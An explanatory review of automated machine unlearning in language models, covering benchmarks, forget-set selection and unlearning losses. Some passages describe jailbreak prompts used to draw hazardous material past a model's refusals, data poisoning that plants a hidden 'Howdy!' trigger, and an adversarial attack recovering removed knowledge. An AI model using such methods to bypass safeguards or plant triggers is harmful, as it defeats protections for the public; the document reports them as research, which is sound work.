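# Trade-offs in fully automated machine unlearning between precision, cost, utility and safety guarantees

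## What automated unlearning is and the four things asked of it

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that chosen data, facts or abilities no longer influence it, while the model keeps the rest of what it learned. Interest in it began with privacy. The European Union's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right to demand erasure of their personal data, but deleting a record from a company's database doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. More recently, developers have also hoped to use unlearning for safety, by removing knowledge that would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Automated unlearning gives some of this work to software. It is fully automated when no person chooses the data, the method or the settings, or decides when to accept the result.

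People want four things from an automated unlearning system. It should remove only the intended material, use little compute, leave the model as useful as before for other work, and provide some assurance that the removed material will not return. Each is achievable to some degree alone, but achieving all four together is difficult.

### Removing data and removing an ability

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. A language model trained on a large crawl of the web may correctly answer factual questions about this person, who may not want it to. The developer could delete the article and train a new model from scratch, but that costs roughly as much as the original training, and the next request may arrive a month later. Unlearning is an attempt to reach the same result by training the existing model a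 little further.

Now suppose the developer wants the model to be useless to a bioterrorist. The model's abilities in virology rest on a great many papers, textbooks and web pages, most of them harmless. Removing an ability like this, which may rest on many records nobody has identified, is called capability removal. The Wikipedia case is data removal, which takes out the influence of identified training records. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) regard privacy and legal compliance as the most viable use of unlearning because the data points are identifiable. They expect capability removal to be much harder, since a model might rebuild a deleted chemical synthesis route by recombining benign knowledge it has kept.

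The field's vocabulary comes from data removal. The *forget set* contains examples that represent what the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains examples that represent what it should keep. The *retrained reference*, a model trained from scratch without the forget set, is the standard of comparison. Unlearning is *exact* if the resulting model is statistically the same as the retrained reference. The comparison is statistical because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines exactness as equality between the whole range of models that unlearning could produce and the range that retraining could produce, so agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough. *Approximate* unlearning needs only to come close, and nearly all work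 on large language models is of this kind.

Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that full retraining to produce the reference model is generally infeasible for large models, and that outside auditors cannot access proprietary training data. They therefore set a looser goal, that the model should no longer hold the content of the forget set and should preserve everything else. In capability removal, the retrained reference is undefined if nobody knows which records gave the model the capability, because nobody can say which records to exclude. In practice, researchers assemble a forget set of texts about the unwanted subject and treat the problem as if it were data removal.

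Unlearning is easy to confuse with deleting source records or training a model to refuse questions. Deleting a record does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Refusal training blocks the answer, but the underlying knowledge may remain recoverable. Xu and colleagues call this behavioural suppression and do not accept refusal alone as evidence of removal.

### The stages of a system

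Xu and colleagues divide the handling of a removal request into seven stages, some of which deal with copies outside the model, in search indexes, caches and the memories of AI agents. For a single model, there are six steps: receiving the request, choosing the target data, choosing a method and its settings, training, verifying the result, and maintaining it. Some of these steps are much easier to automate than others.

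Handling a request requires deciding what to remove, what to keep, and whether the requester has the authority to make it. A program can do most of this for a customer who wants an account record removed, by matching names and checking permissions. But if a government or a safety team wants "dangerous chemistry" removed, someone has to decide what the phrase covers, and full automation would leave that decision to software.

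Choosing the target data means turning the request into a forget set and a retain set. Maini and colleagues divide real-world unlearning into finding the forget set and carrying out the removal, and they say their benchmark addresses only the removal because it supplies the forget set. They think finding a good retain set is just as difficult. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had to choose both sets by human judgement. They collected biology papers from PubMed and software documents from GitHub as forget data. They also built retain sets specific to each subject but did not use them, because their method worked better when the retained text (general Wikipedia articles) was unlike the forgotten text. An automated system would have to make such choices through a search, a classifier or a second language model.

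The method is the rule for changing the model. One simple method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards, so that each step makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. Other methods steer the model's internal activations away from their usual values or train it on substitute answers. Every method has settings, such as the size of each training step, the number of passes over the data, and the weight given to retention relative to forgetting. In an automated system, a program tries combinations and keeps the one with the best score. The choice of score then replaces the researcher's judgement, including about how much loss of ability is acceptable.

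Training is already automatic in that software carries out every step, but a person usually decides when to stop. Maini and colleagues chose five passes in advance for their main runs. Some of their models began producing gibberish after only two, so an unattended system needs a stopping rule that can detect this.

Verification means testing the model and accepting or rejecting it. Xu and colleagues propose that, before seeing results, the operator set thresholds for what remains of the target, retained usefulness and unintended change. The operator would accept the model only if it meets every threshold in every condition tested. A program can easily apply this rule, but it cannot make up for a missing test, which they argue leaves the claim of removal unsupported.

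Maintenance covers what happens afterwards. In a footnote to *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks for her data to be removed and Bob asks for the same 31 days later. They take the GDPR to require action within 30 days, so the developer cannot process the two requests together and must process Bob's on a model already altered for Alice. Automating this stage means letting such changes accumulate without a person checking the model between them.

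### The four goals and how researchers measure them

*Removal precision* is how closely what a model loses matches what it was meant to lose. It requires both coverage and specificity. Coverage means that nothing intended for removal survives, even when a question is reworded. Specificity means that nothing else is damaged. Researchers measure coverage with questions about the target and specificity with questions about closely related topics, where damage shows up. In one run by Maini and colleagues, as a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model unlearned facts about ten invented authors, its answers about other invented authors got sharply worse. Its answers about real authors declined less, and its general knowledge hardly changed.

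*Computational cost* is measured in processor hours, memory or training steps, usually relative to retraining. Maini and colleagues' task requires that the work grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set, which excludes any method that needs a pass over all the retained data. An automated system that searches over methods needs more computation than a single training run, because it must train and test every candidate. Tests can also be slow: a single adversarial attack that Li and colleagues ran against an unlearned model took more than seven hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

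*Utility* is how well the model still does everything it was not meant to forget. Researchers usually measure it with broad knowledge tests and ratings of conversation. Utility overlaps with specificity, but the distinction is useful because a model can lose a whole neighbouring subject while its average score on a broad test barely changes. Maini and colleagues combine nine measurements by their harmonic mean, which falls close to zero if any one of them does, so good results on the others cannot make up for a very low one.

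*Safety guarantees* come in two forms that people often confuse. A formal guarantee is a proven bound on how far the unlearned model can differ from the retrained reference, under stated assumptions about the model and its training. Empirical assurance is evidence that the removed material did not come back under the conditions tested. Tests may use reworded questions, hostile prompts or inspection of the model's internals, or they may check for *relearning*, the return of removed knowledge after a little further training.

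Formal guarantees and empirical assurance cannot replace each other. A formal guarantee can cover every possible prompt, but it concerns only the influence of the records in the forget set. A model could satisfy it and still explain how to culture a pathogen if it had learned this from other records. Empirical assurance directly addresses whether the model gives the dangerous answer, but only for the attacks and prompts tested. For example, Li and colleagues used an attack that extracted hazardous answers from the original model in under 50 optimisation steps but produced only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. The difference is large, but they used one attack and two prompts, one from biology and one from cybersecurity, and describe the experiment as qualitative.

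### Three benchmarks

Most measurements in this field come from a few shared tests. One of them, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), tests data removal under laboratory conditions. Maini and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. They trained a model on all 4,000 pairs, then set the task of making it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictitious, the model can have learned about them only from these pairs. The retrained reference is also practical to produce, because it requires repeating only the short final round of training without the chosen authors.

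TOFU measures forgetting by comparing the unlearned model with that reference. For each question about a forgotten author, the researchers calculate the probability each model assigns to several wrong answers relative to a reworded version of the right one. They then use a standard statistical test to check whether the two models' ratios could come from the same distribution. The p-value is the "forget quality" score. A low value means that the test detected a difference, so traces of the forgotten authors, or of the unlearning itself, remain. A high value means that it found no difference, which is weaker than showing there is none, particularly for the smallest forget set, which has only 40 questions. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models, so much of what researchers know about unlearning comes from tests on invented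 authors.

In MUSE, Lee and colleagues test unlearning on real text. The material to forget is BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, and the material to keep is other news articles and a fan-written encyclopaedia of the Potter books. They score six properties, three for the data owner and three for the developer. The data owner wants the model to be unable to reproduce the text word for word, unable to answer questions about it, and free of any sign that the text was in the training data. The developer wants the model to keep its utility and the unlearning method to handle large removals and successive requests.

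Lee and colleagues give an example of why the hidden sign of past training matters. If an outsider can tell that a patient's record helped to train a model for diagnosing a disease, the outsider has learned something about the patient's health, whether or not the model can recite the record. The test for this sign works because a model usually predicts text from its training data unusually well. Unlearning can fail the test by leaving the predictions too good or by making them so abnormally bad that the text still stands out. Pushing harder on forgetting therefore does not always improve privacy. Of the eight methods in the original study, most reduced recitation and factual recall to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage of this sort.

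WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests capability removal. It consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which experts wrote to be close to hazardous knowledge without revealing the most sensitive parts. (One version of the paper counts 4,157 questions and calls its unlearning method CUT; later accounts give 3,668 questions and a method named RMU.) The unlearning method uses papers and documents on the same subjects for training, and the questions are held back to test whether the removal carried over. Li and colleagues paired WMDP with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, to check general knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this pairing, again with domain papers to forget and Wikipedia text to keep.

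Each question offers four answers, so a model that knows nothing and guesses will be right a quarter of the time. Complete removal therefore looks like 25%, and zero would be a bad sign, since a model has to recognise the right answer in order to avoid it every time. It also means that the distance above 25 is the quantity to watch. These are the percentages that Li and colleagues reported for Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before unlearning and after four different methods:

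| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| After LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 |
| After SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 |
| After SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| After CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |

SSD removed about a quarter of the model's above-chance score on hazardous biology, but also half of its above-chance general score. By the same measure, CUT removed nearly nine-tenths of the biology score and less than a twentieth of the general score. On these two averages, CUT seems to have almost solved the conflict between removal and utility, but the losses within MMLU were uneven. Zephyr kept its college biology and college computer science scores after CUT, while its scores dropped steeply in virology and computer security, which a vaccine researcher or a network defender would need. An automated system that measured harm only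 by the MMLU average would have accepted this model.

### The claim of January 2025

In the best-known statement of how these goals conflict in automated systems, Barez and colleagues write (section 4.7) that fully automated unlearning systems "consistently struggle" with three balances: precision of removal against computational efficiency, utility against safety guarantees, and general safety rules against the requirements of particular contexts. The first two each set one of the four goals against another. The third is different because it concerns what the request should be, before any training starts. Barez and colleagues suggest that combining automated detection with human oversight may be necessary, but concede that oversight is hard to scale.

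The sentence names no system and gives no measurement. It cites only *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which is about lifelong model editing, the repeated correction or updating of facts in a language model. Editing is related to unlearning but has a different aim, since an editor has a new answer to put in and an unlearner often has nothing to replace the old one. *WISE* describes a three-way conflict between remembering all the edits, applying them to reworded questions and leaving unrelated knowledge alone. That conflict doesn't involve computation, safety guarantees or differences of context. Barez and colleagues also cite *WISE* one section earlier, on removal requests that arrive in sequence, where it is much more relevant.

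The claim may still be true despite the poor citation, and some of the figures above fit it. But "consistently" makes it a claim about many systems, which a paper on editing cannot support. Any support would have to come from measurements of unlearning itself, at each stage that someone has tried to automate.

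## How an automated system decides what to remove

Suppose a safety team tells an automated system to remove a model's knowledge of biosecurity. The system can't train on a single word, so it has to turn the request into a forget set and a retain set. It can either generate the texts with a language model or search for them in existing data.

The choice of forget data can matter as much as the unlearning method. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) applied one method, RMU, to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with forget sets from five different sources. The model initially scored 71% on the WMDP biology questions and 64% on MMLU. After unlearning, it scored between 27% and 70% on WMDP biology and between 45% and 63% on MMLU, depending on the forget set.

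### Records and abilities

Even a request about records takes work, because before training, software cuts text into tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and packs text from thousands of sources together. *OriginBlame* (2026) explains that this processing destroys the link between a line of training data and the person who wrote it. The paper's tool preserves that link, so a developer can turn one contributor's request into a forget set. But the tool needs sources that already name their authors, such as a wiki's revision history or a software project's change log, so it wouldn't find what somebody else wrote about a private individual.

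The same fact may also appear in other words. Xu, Du and colleagues distinguish the *real* forget set, the exact passages in the training data, from an *ideal* one that adds every passage with the same meaning. They tested the difference on TOFU's smallest task, forgetting two invented authors, by having the model reword each statement and adding the rewordings to the forget set. The forget-quality score rose from 0.08 to 0.92 with one unlearning method, OBLIVIATE, and by between 0.02 and 0.13 with four others.

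A developer who wants to remove an ability has no such list of passages to start from. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes calling data removal "untraining" and reserving "unlearning" for removing a behaviour using examples of it. The forget set for an ability is only a sample, and the developer can't be sure that unlearning it will also remove the rest of the ability. It sometimes does, and the paper cites work in which models that unlearned some kinds of harmful response also lost other kinds that were not in the forget set.

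A developer might try to trace the ability back to the records responsible. But according to *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), the training examples that most influence a factual answer often don't state the fact. They support it indirectly, by teaching the model about the people or things involved and how such things are usually related. A search for documents that state dangerous facts would miss these indirect examples. The paper also notes that a benchmark samples only one facet of a capability, so tracing a model's WMDP answers would find the records behind those answers but perhaps not the records behind the rest of the capability.

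A complete list of what to remove might not be enough either. *Position* (2026) describes experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues on poisoned data, meaning examples that an attacker plants to give a model a hidden bad behaviour. Even when the forget set contained exactly the planted examples, existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour.

### Writing a textbook to forget

If nobody can list the records, a system can write its own sample of the field. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, do this with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model. The user types the name of a field, and the program does the rest:

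1. It asks the model for ten subdomains of the field.
2. For each subdomain it asks for 20 bullet points on essential concepts and applications. It does this separately for four kinds of reader, from elementary school pupils to PhD students, which gives 10 × 20 × 4 = 800 points.
3. For each point it asks for five textbook chapters, 4,000 in all.
4. It splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest as the forget set.

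The first two steps add variety, because a model given the same request for a chapter on biosecurity thousands of times tends to repeat itself. The retain set, by contrast, is WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for every field.

Zhu and colleagues compared the textbook with the papers that WMDP's experts had chosen and with two cheap automatic alternatives. One was a list of 20,000 key facts that GPT-4o-mini produced from a keyword. The other was a set of existing documents that a filter had marked as belonging to the field. They used two models and three unlearning methods (RMU and two others, RR and ELM), trying several settings for each. These are the percentages for biosecurity with RMU:

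| Forget set | Mistral 7B: WMDP biology | Mistral 7B: MMLU | Llama 3 8B: WMDP biology | Llama 3 8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 67.5 | 59.6 | 71.0 | 63.8 |
| Expert-chosen papers | 30.9 | 56.9 | 27.8 | 59.7 |
| Synthetic textbook | 30.9 | 58.4 | 49.2 | 59.7 |
| Filtered documents | 31.7 | 51.4 | 56.7 | 59.8 |
| Keyword facts | 45.7 | 62.8 | 71.2 | 59.7 |

On Mistral, unlearning with the textbook lowered the hazardous biology score exactly as much as unlearning with the expert papers, and it did less damage to related knowledge. The model's college medicine score fell from 57.8 to 53.6 with the textbook and to 44.3 with the papers. On Llama 3, the textbook removed only 47% of the model's above-chance score on hazardous biology, compared with 94% for the expert papers.

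Zhu and colleagues score each run by giving equal weight to the percentage fall in the target score and the percentage change in general ability. On biosecurity, the textbook scored 2 to 13 points below the expert papers in five of six combinations of model and method. On cybersecurity, it scored higher than the expert set or within a point of it in five of six. They write that the textbook "consistently outperforms" the cheap alternatives, which is too strong, because at least one of those alternatives scored higher in four of the twelve combinations.

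The comparison with filtering also favours the textbook, because the textbook program received the words "biosecurity" and "cybersecurity" while the filters looked for the much broader "Biology" and "Computer Science". Unlearning all of biology can be expected to hurt general performance, and with RR on Mistral, the filtered set lowered MMLU to 28.6%, close to guessing. A filter with a narrower instruction might have done better.

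When Zhu and colleagues used the Harry Potter novels as the forget set for Llama 3 with RMU, the model still answered 37% of multiple-choice questions about the books correctly, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 75% to 21%. When they used a synthetic textbook about the novels instead, the model answered 26% of the Potter questions correctly, about what guessing would give, and scored 73% on GSM8K. The textbook had the better combined score in all six combinations, though in two of them the paper prints identical accuracies for both forget sets, which looks like a copying error. The textbook probably works better because it is dense with the names and facts the model should forget, whereas a novel is mostly ordinary English, so training the model to forget it also damages the model's handling of ordinary English.

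### Searching existing data

The textbook method requires a named field. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different situation, in which a deployed model has produced one unwanted answer and the developer doesn't know which parts of a huge training set caused it.

Their method, RASLIK, compares gradients. The gradient of a text is a long list of numbers, one for each adjustable parameter, that gives the direction in which to move the parameters to change how well the model predicts that text. If two texts have gradients pointing the same way, learning one also helps the model to produce the other. For an unwanted answer *y* and a training example *x* with gradients *g(y)* and *g(x)*, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

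ρ(y, x) = g(y) · g(x) / (‖g(y)‖ ‖g(x)‖)

A score near 1 means learning *x* pushes the model towards the unwanted answer, so *x* goes into the forget set. A strongly negative score means learning *x* pushes the model away from that answer, so *x* goes into the retain set. "Antipodal" in the title refers to this search in the opposite direction.

Comparing gradients takes a lot of computation because each has millions of entries or more. RASLIK uses random projections to compress each gradient into a "sketch" of 65,536 numbers that roughly preserves the angles between gradients. Scoring 52,000 training examples against one answer took 42 seconds with sketches and 6,480 seconds with full gradients. Keyword search took 8 seconds. Language models are trained on far larger collections. At the sketching rate, scoring a billion documents would take more than nine days for each unwanted answer, and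 the sketches alone would fill about 250 terabytes.

Liu and colleagues hope to achieve a "data Pareto improvement". A developer could plot every model that one pair of forget and retain sets can produce, with forgetting on one axis and retention on the other. The best models form a frontier, along which more forgetting means less retention. Changing the training settings moves the developer along this frontier. Better data could move the whole frontier outward, so that the developer gets more forgetting for the same loss of retention, or the same forgetting for a smaller loss.

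To test this, they planted the target themselves. In one dataset, they mixed 52,000 ordinary instructions with 5,000 examples that taught a model to answer in science fiction whenever a prompt began with "Howdy!" They then measured how far the unlearned model's answers overlapped with reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where overlap should be low on the target and high on everything else. For OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, unlearning with data from a keyword search gave 0.28 on the target and 0.46 elsewhere, while RASLIK's data gave 0.27 and 0.56. RASLIK therefore improved both forgetting and retention, rather than trading one for the other. The "oracle", which used labels to draw the forget set from the planted examples, gave 0.24 and 0.42. It forgot more than RASLIK but retained less, so neither was better on both measures.

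The gains were uneven elsewhere. On a second dataset, about an invented world, every selection method, including random choice, left OLMo's overlap on ordinary questions between 0.24 and 0.30, so careful selection helped very little. On TOFU with Pythia, a smaller model, RASLIK clearly beat the oracle with one unlearning method (0.23 on the target and 0.47 elsewhere, against 0.50 and 0.45). But when Liu and colleagues kept RASLIK's forget set in that run and picked the retain set at random, overlap on the target rose from 0.23 to 0.55. The retain set therefore matters a lot too, and a system that optimizes only the forget set, as the textbook method does, may address only half of the problem.

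These experiments are also easier than the real task. Liu and colleagues added the unwanted behaviour in a short final round of training and set the forget set's size to match the number of planted examples. A developer who wants to remove an ability the model learned in its original training would not know how many examples produced it, and those examples might be scattered across the whole corpus.

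### What a filter misses and what it takes by mistake

Any search can miss relevant material (a failure of coverage) or select irrelevant material (a failure of specificity). When the target is rare, even a filter that seems accurate can select mostly irrelevant material.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a collection holds a million documents, of which 2,000 are relevant. The filter recognises 95% of the relevant documents and wrongly marks 0.5% of the others.

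| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Marked by the filter | 1,900 | 4,990 | 6,890 |
| Left unmarked | 100 | 993,010 | 993,110 |

Only about 28% of the documents the filter marks are relevant (1,900 of 6,890), because even a 0.5% false-positive rate produces many false positives in a very large collection. To raise that share to 90%, the filter would need a false-positive rate of about 0.02%. The same calculation applies to filtering data before training.

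A slower, more careful model could check the 6,890 marked documents. If it also kept 95% of the relevant ones and 5% of the rest, the forget set would have 1,805 relevant documents and about 250 irrelevant ones, making it 88% relevant. But the number of missed documents would rise from 100 to 195. More processing can therefore give a developer a cleaner forget set, though it may also leave out more relevant documents. The tension between precision and computation, the first in the claim by Barez and colleagues, is thus present before any unlearning begins.

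Missed documents may matter less than one would expect. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) discarded a random 95% of WMDP's biology forget set and unlearned with the rest. Zephyr-7B then scored 28.0% on the biology questions, compared with 30.5% after unlearning with the full set, and the two MMLU scores were within a point of each other. The smaller set needed more passes over the data. Even the keywords alone, without the surrounding sentences, produced most of the effect.

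Pal and colleagues suspect that the documents overlap so heavily that any few hundred can represent the rest. But the documents a filter misses are not a random sample. If it overlooks every paper that uses an unfamiliar term, the model may retain a whole subtopic. Pal and colleagues also found that, in some cases, models that had unlearned from small sets recovered the lost knowledge faster when later trained on unrelated maths problems. An incomplete set is less acceptable when a person asks for their records to be removed, because they are owed the removal of every record, including the hundred that the filter missed.

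Documents removed by mistake tend to come from subjects neighbouring the target, where a filter has the most trouble deciding what to remove. Experts have trouble with these cases too. The WMDP biology set, for example, includes a passage on bacteria in urine samples and another on viruses as carriers for vaccines. Whether such text belongs in the set depends partly on who will use the model.

On-topic text can also do damage. Zhu and colleagues tested a cybersecurity forget set that earlier researchers had scraped from write-ups of hacking competitions. Unlearning this set with RMU lowered Mistral's cybersecurity score to 27%, nearly as low as guessing, but it also lowered the model's GSM8K score from 50% to 4.5%, while its MMLU score didn't change. One plausible reason is that these write-ups are worked solutions, so a model trained to avoid them may also become less likely to work through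 a problem.

### How far synthetic sets can go

The case for synthetic forget sets is strongest where no expert-curated set exists. Zhu and colleagues estimate that expert curation may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars for a set of hazardous knowledge, and a developer who discovers a new danger can't wait for one. A synthetic set requires no access to the training data, and it avoids the problem of filtering a large corpus for a few relevant documents. If a few hundred varied documents can represent a field, as Pal and colleagues' results suggest, the synthetic set doesn't have to cover everything in it.

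The best result comes from BiForget, the system in *From Domains to Instances*, which has the model write the text it will unlearn. BiForget starts with questions about the field's main concepts and stops when new answers add little variety. It then uses jailbreak prompts, designed to get past a model's refusals, to draw out material that ordinary questions miss. It also keeps question-and-answer pairs to which the model assigns unusually high probability, a sign of memorisation. With RMU on Llama 3, BiForget's set brought the WMDP biology score down to 26.5% and left MMLU at 62.7%. The expert set gave 28.4% and 59.1%, so the synthetic set did better on both. Building a set this way is cheap compared with expert labour. The Harry Potter set took about five hours on one H100, a data-centre processor.

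On cybersecurity, where Llama 3's knowledge was weaker, BiForget's sets removed less than the expert set did with all three unlearning methods. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak knowledge, which makes its description of the field poorer. Removal may still matter in such a field, because a model that can't write a good chapter on a subject may still be able to pick out a correct answer, or reconstruct one with help.

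More generally, a synthetic set contains what the model that wrote it associates with the field. Zhu and colleagues' biosecurity textbook has a passage about tea in Asian cultures and another about involving local communities in governance, neither of which would help anyone build a weapon. The instructions asked for an "age-appropriate" textbook, which is an odd requirement for a text meant to collect dangerous knowledge. The results also depend heavily on which model writes the textbook. When Zhu and colleagues used RR to remove biosecurity knowledge from Mistral, a textbook by Mistral brought the WMDP score down to 27%, one by GPT-4o-mini to 32%, and one by Llama 3 only to 49%, all with the same instructions. An automated system could not have told from the finished textbooks that Llama 3's was so much weaker.

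The results also depend on who does the unlearning, even with the same recipe. When Xu and colleagues reran the GPT-4o-mini style of textbook on Llama 3 with RMU, they got 33% on WMDP biology and 45% on MMLU, while Zhu and colleagues had reported 49% and 60%. The rerun removed more hazardous knowledge but did far more damage to general ability, so neither pair of figures measures the quality of the data alone.

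A person still has to name the field. "Biosecurity" and "biology" produce very different forget sets, and the program has no step for checking which one the safety team meant. Zhu and colleagues also chose the best training settings by checking each candidate against WMDP's questions, which human experts wrote, so their claim that the method needs only a domain name is true of building the forget set but not of the whole process. For a new field without such a test, someone would have to write one or have a language model do it. A model that left a topic out of the textbook could easily leave it out of the test as well, and the system would then report a successful removal even if the knowledge remained.

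## How removing and keeping compete inside one training objective

Once a system has a forget set and a retain set, it has to combine them into a single number that training can reduce. That number is a loss, a score that is high when the model does badly, and training changes the model's parameters in small steps so that the loss falls. Most unlearning methods for language models compute one loss on each set and add them:

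L(θ) = F(θ) + λR(θ) + κD(θ, θ₀)

Here θ is the model's parameters. The forget loss F is low when the model no longer predicts the forget set, and the retain loss R is low when it still predicts the retain set. The optional last term penalises distance from the original model, θ₀, which can limit damage to knowledge that the retain set doesn't cover. A person or a search program has to choose the weights λ and κ before training. The retain loss is usually cross-entropy, −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to text y after prompt x. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

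### Four common methods

*Gradient ascent* uses only the forget set and reverses the sign of the ordinary loss:

F = log p(y|x)

Lowering this loss makes the forget text less probable, but the loss has no lower bound. Each tenfold drop in probability lowers the loss by another 2.3, so training never reaches a minimum. The steps also get larger as the forgetting succeeds. For a single token, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for that token is 1 − p, which is 0.1 when the model gives the token a 90% chance and 0.99 when it gives the token a 1% chance. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) attributes exploding gradients and model collapse to this missing bound.

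*BLUR* (Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows the collapse on the news articles in MUSE. After gradient ascent, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored zero on questions about both the forgotten and the retained articles, down from 55 on the retained ones. In the paper's sample answers, it produced only rows of dots. On TOFU's task of forgetting ten invented authors, the forget-quality score fell from about 10⁻¹³ before unlearning to 10⁻¹¹⁹ afterwards. By this test, the model resembled the retrained reference even less than it had before unlearning.

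*Gradient difference* adds the retain loss to gradient ascent:

L = log p(y|x) on the forget set − λ log p(y|x) on the retain set

Each step now lowers the probability of the forget text and raises that of the retained text. The outcome depends heavily on λ, and a value that works for one model can be useless for another. In *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, Jin, Bu and colleagues (2025) tried three values of λ on TOFU's task of forgetting 20 authors. They measured how much of each correct answer the model reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before unlearning, both models below scored 1.00 on both the forget set and the retain set.

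| Retain weight λ | Phi-1.5: forget set | Phi-1.5: retain set | Mistral 7B: forget set | Mistral 7B: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 1/9 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

None of the three weights gave a good result on either model. Equal weights removed nearly all the answers Phi-1.5 was meant to forget but left almost all of them in Mistral. The forget term in the loss also remains unbounded. Entesari and colleagues found that, after gradient difference, their two largest TOFU models (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B) wrote nothing when asked about a forgotten author. A language model acting as judge gave these empty responses full or nearly full marks for forgetting.

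*Negative preference optimization*, or NPO, treats the forget text as a bad answer and compares the model's current probability for it, p, with the original model's, p₀:

F = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

The NPO loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β). This factor equals 1 at the start, when p and p₀ are the same, so NPO begins like gradient ascent. The factor then shrinks towards zero as the text becomes less probable. For a 40-token answer with β = 0.1, if the model comes to give each token about 60% of its original probability, the whole answer becomes roughly 500 million times less likely and the factor falls to about 0.24.

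NPO still often removes too little of what the model should forget and damages too much of what it should keep. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' tests on MUSE's news articles, NPO with λ = 1 cut scores by almost a third on both forgotten articles (63.9 to 43.9) and retained articles (55.2 to 37.5). In Jin and colleagues' TOFU tests, it reduced both scores to zero on Phi-1.5 but left both near 0.7 on Llama 2.

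*Representation misdirection*, the RMU of the earlier sections, works on the model's internal activations instead of its output. Let M(x; θ) be the list of numbers that one chosen layer produces for the text x, let u be a random direction fixed in advance, and let c be a chosen size. The two losses are

F = ‖M(x; θ) − c·u‖² on the forget set

R = ‖M(x; θ) − M(x; θ₀)‖² on the retain set

RMU trains the model to move its activations for forget text towards a single meaningless point, which leaves the later layers with little usable information. For retained text, it keeps the activations close to their original values, so the retain loss is itself a penalty on distance from the original model. Neither loss can fall below zero, which makes RMU much more stable than gradient ascent.

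RMU usually fails by damaging knowledge that resembles the forget set, such as the virology that Zephyr lost along with the hazardous biology. It should have particular trouble when the forget and retain sets look alike, as in MUSE's news task, where both consist of news articles. On that task, Entesari and colleagues found that RMU cut a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's score on retained articles from 0.43 to 0.23. On the 7-billion-parameter version, it did less damage but also removed less.

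### When a single step can improve both losses

The forget and retain losses each have a gradient, g_f and g_r. A training step moves the parameters against the weighted sum of the two:

θ ← θ − η(g_f + λg_r)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. To see when the losses conflict, suppose that both gradients have length 1 and that the cosine of the angle between them is −0.6. They point in largely opposite directions, so a step that lowers one loss tends to raise the other. For a small step, the changes are approximately

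change in F = −η(1 − 0.6λ)

change in R = −η(λ − 0.6)

The forget loss falls only if λ is below 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The retain loss falls only if λ is above 0.6. These are the changes for four values of λ, in units of η:

| λ | Change in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | +0.2 | −1.4 |

The range of λ that improves both losses narrows as the conflict gets worse. At a cosine of −0.9, λ must lie between 0.90 and 1.11, and at −0.99 it must lie between 0.99 and 1.01. At −1 no λ works, because every step that improves one loss harms the other. If the cosine is zero or positive, any positive λ works.

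Real gradients don't have length 1, and their lengths change during training. If the forget gradient is ten times as long as the retain gradient, the window at a cosine of −0.6 runs from 6 to 16.7, so a λ of 1 would harm retention at every step. A weight inside the window at the start of training can easily be outside it a hundred steps later. The calculation also assumes small steps. With a high learning rate, the curvature of the losses matters, and one step can make both losses worse.

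Reisizadeh and colleagues measured the cosine during about a thousand steps of NPO on MUSE's news articles and found it was negative most of the time. They also found that, with a fixed λ, the loss favoured by each step kept switching between forgetting and retention. The three other values of λ they tried gave the same pattern.

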